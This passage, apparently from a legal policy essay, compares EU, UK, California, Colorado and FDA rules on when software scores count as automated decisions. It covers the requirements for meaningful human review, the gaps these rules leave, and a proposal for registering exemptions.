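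Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This could help someone in OQ's position, because she could ask the bank, which knows its own cut-off, without having to prove that the score had played a determining role. The bank might still deny that it decided "on the basis of" the score. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

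The high-risk duties for hiring, credit and the other listed uses were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has moved the start date for these uses to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, to 2 August 2028.

### Human involvement in Britain and California

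The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. If a significant decision is solely automated, the organisation must tell the person affected and let them make their case, get a human to intervene, and contest the result.

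The Act does not define "meaningful" in detail, but it lets ministers make regulations about what counts. The recruiter's involvement would probably count as meaningful, because she reads each application and can reject the advice. Her employer would have more trouble showing this if she looked only at the scores.

A company in SCHUFA's position might also fare better in Britain. The Act's definition depends on human involvement in taking a decision, so a credit agency could argue that only its customers take decisions, and that their staff are involved in doing so. The CJEU's contrary ruling came after Britain left the EU and does not bind British courts.

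The Act also made it easier for organisations to use solely automated decisions. Previously, they could make such decisions only under a few exceptions, as is still the case under Article 22 of the GDPR. Now they can make most of them if they provide the safeguards. The stricter rules remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The government said the change would let organisations use automation more widely, while the Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, opposed it as a loss of protection.

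California's privacy agency began with a much broader test. Its November 2024 draft covered technology used to "substantially facilitate" human decision-making, meaning that a person used its output as a key factor. The draft gave the example of a score that a human reviewer used as a primary factor in a significant decision. Businesses objected to the draft's cost and breadth, and Governor Gavin Newsom urged the agency to narrow it. Privacy groups and unions wanted to keep the broader wording because employers and lenders usually leave the final step to a person.

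The final rules, approved in September 2025, cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. A business does this if it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For a person's involvement to count, she must:

1. know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
2. review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
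3. have the authority to make or change the decision.

Businesses that use such technology for significant decisions must comply with these rules from 1 January 2027.

The draft could have covered the recruiter's score, but the final rules don't, although the software and her use of it are the same. The final rules exclude someone who merely signs whatever the system recommends, and they might exclude the Douglas County caseworkers who admitted that they didn't know what the scores meant. But they set no minimum time for a review and don't expressly forbid targets. An employer could arguably meet all three conditions while disciplining recruiters who disagreed with the software too often, much as naviHealth reportedly disciplined staff whose patients stayed longer than predicted.

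### Colorado's two attempts

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The original act covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in an important decision, such as one about a job, a loan or a home. To qualify, an AI output only had to help make the decision and be capable of changing the outcome. A federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 while a legal challenge continued (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The governor signed the replacement on 14 May (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

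The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers technology that "materially influences" a decision. This means the output must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying, or otherwise meaningfully altering" how someone makes the decision.

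Lawyers disagree about whether the new test covers more than the old one. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that the threshold may be lower, since more than minimal sounds like less than "substantial". Another law firm, ZwillGen, considers the new test somewhat narrower. ZwillGen's view fits the definitions better, because the old law covered an output that could alter the outcome, while the new one requires that the output did alter it.

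Showing that a score actually affected a decision is much harder. An employer might know that the score had changed some results without knowing whose, as in Dane County, so it could not tell which rejected applicants were entitled to a notice.

Colorado's attorney general published draft rules in August 2026 with two possible standards for "materially influence". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, explains them on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. Under the first standard, any more than trifling effect would be enough. The second would require the output to be a substantial factor and would let a business rebut that conclusion. Crenshaw prefers the second because, he argues, the first could cover a manager who saw a score but independently reached the same conclusion using other evidence.

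A manager's agreement with a score doesn't prove that the score influenced the decision. But the employer, not the applicant, has the records of how the manager decided, so it is reasonable to presume influence and let the employer rebut it, as Germany's Federal Court of Justice did with SCHUFA. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives 23 September as the deadline for a revised draft and 26 October as the hearing date, so the final wording of the rules may differ.

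Colorado's approach is broader than New York's. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gives the example of an employer that rejects an applicant after giving a software score the same weight as its interviewers' scores. The employer would have to tell the applicant that it used the software and that the two kinds of score counted equally. In New York, equal weight would usually keep the software outside the rules.

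If a score was one of the main reasons for a refusal, the employer would also have to disclose the score and the personal data behind it. A deployer that could not explain how the software influenced the decision would break the rules. Crenshaw objects that this effectively bans any system that can't produce individual explanations. He is probably right about the effect, though American lenders already have to give specific reasons for refusing credit, however complex their models are.

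People who receive an unfavorable decision can ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training, authority to change the result, and access to the main factors behind the score. They must also consider the original evidence and not default to the software's output. According to Crenshaw, the draft rules would also bar subordinates of the original decision-maker from doing the review. That would help junior employees who are afraid to contradict their manager, but a firm with four staff might have nobody else to do it.

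Crenshaw also criticises a passage in the draft that treats a full reversal as a sign that a review was meaningful. A careful reviewer may confirm most decisions because most are sound, and a careless one may reverse good decisions. A better sign would be a record of what evidence the reviewer read and why it supported the result.

The Colorado law also addresses the argument that a score only advises. A company can't cite its use of automated technology as a defense against liability under other laws. In a discrimination case, courts must decide how much of the fault belongs to the vendor and how much to the deployer. A vendor is liable only if its software materially influenced the decision and the deployer used it in a way the vendor had, for example, intended, advertised or contracted for. A vendor that advertises automatic rejection would find it hard to avoid liability by writing "advisory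 only" in its contracts. The two companies also can't use a contract to make one pay for discrimination caused by the other's acts.

These protections have large gaps. Only the attorney general can enforce the duties to notify people and review decisions, and must usually give a company 60 days to correct a fixable violation. The duties also mostly don't apply to organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, including health insurers, so they would probably not help a patient whose insurer stopped paying after a prediction by nH Predict.

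### Clinical software that a doctor can check

American law on medical software makes a checkable explanation a reason for *less* regulation. Under a 2016 statute, some software that advises health professionals does not count as a medical device, so its maker doesn't need the regulator's approval before selling it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains the four conditions. The software must:

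1. not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as heart traces;
2. display, analyse or print medical information;
3. support or provide recommendations to a health professional;
4. be intended to let the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

A tool that reads mammograms fails the first condition, even if it explains its results well. Risk scores are harder to classify. King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* reports that under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software failed the third condition if it gave a risk score for a disease, a time-critical recommendation or only one recommended option. JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* reports that the agency was worried about automation bias. It reasoned that people are more likely to accept a single answer without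 considering other information, and have less time to consider it in an emergency. King & Spalding objected that the statute requires only that software support or provide recommendations, and sets none of these extra limits.

The FDA relaxed its position in January 2026. The agency does not intend to enforce its medical device rules against software that meets the other conditions when only one option is clinically appropriate. Its examples include software that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and similar facts. The FDA will still regulate the same software if it predicts a problem in the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency now treats urgency as part of the fourth condition, because a doctor may be unable to review the basis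 for urgent advice. The FDA has not explained exactly how urgent a decision must be to fail that condition.

This approach gives vendors a reason to show doctors how their software works. But the fourth condition concerns what the vendor intends doctors to be able to do, which may differ from what they do on a busy ward. Jabbour and colleagues found that an image showing what had influenced a biased model barely helped clinicians avoid its mistakes. If software qualifies for the exemption but its explanations don't help, patients lose the protection of the regulator's review and gain little in return.

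### Nominal reviewers and ordinary spreadsheets

A narrow test can make adding a reviewer cheaper than complying. Suppose a company uses software to reject 10,000 applicants a year. If a clerk spends 30 seconds approving each rejection, the work takes about 83 hours, or two working weeks. She would not satisfy California's conditions if she looked only at the score, and British regulators would have good reason to call her involvement meaningless. But the company's records would show that a person had approved every rejection, so a regulator would have to investigate how she worked to discover the problem.

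Broad tests can create paperwork for tools that hardly matter. Crenshaw warns that Colorado's definitions could reach scheduling, attendance monitoring and simple eligibility checks, and that small firms might abandon useful software because they can't afford to comply. The worry is reasonable for the draft rules, although the statute already excludes routine scheduling and many administrative tasks. It also excludes calculators, databases and spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning.

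The exclusion for spreadsheets exempts a landlord who uses one to compare applicants' incomes with the rent. But it might also exempt an agency that puts a points checklist like Kentucky's into a spreadsheet and asks an official to read the total. New York's rules have a similar gap, because they cover only software in which a computer helps choose the inputs or their weights. Kentucky's experience suggests that such simple tools can have a lot of influence.

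Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by setting different thresholds for different duties. Telling a rejected applicant that the recruiter saw a score of 2, and giving the main reasons for that score, costs little, so a law can reasonably require it whenever someone used the score, as the Fair Credit Reporting Act does with reports that contribute "in whole or in part" to a rejection. An independent audit costs much more, so it makes sense to require one only where a score could affect many people or is hard for staff to ignore.

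A law could also require employers that claim an exemption to register it and give their reasons. In New York, such a register would have separated the employers that considered themselves exempt from those that had said nothing. The city could then have asked a sample of those claiming an exemption how much weight they gave their scores and which applications their recruiters had opened.
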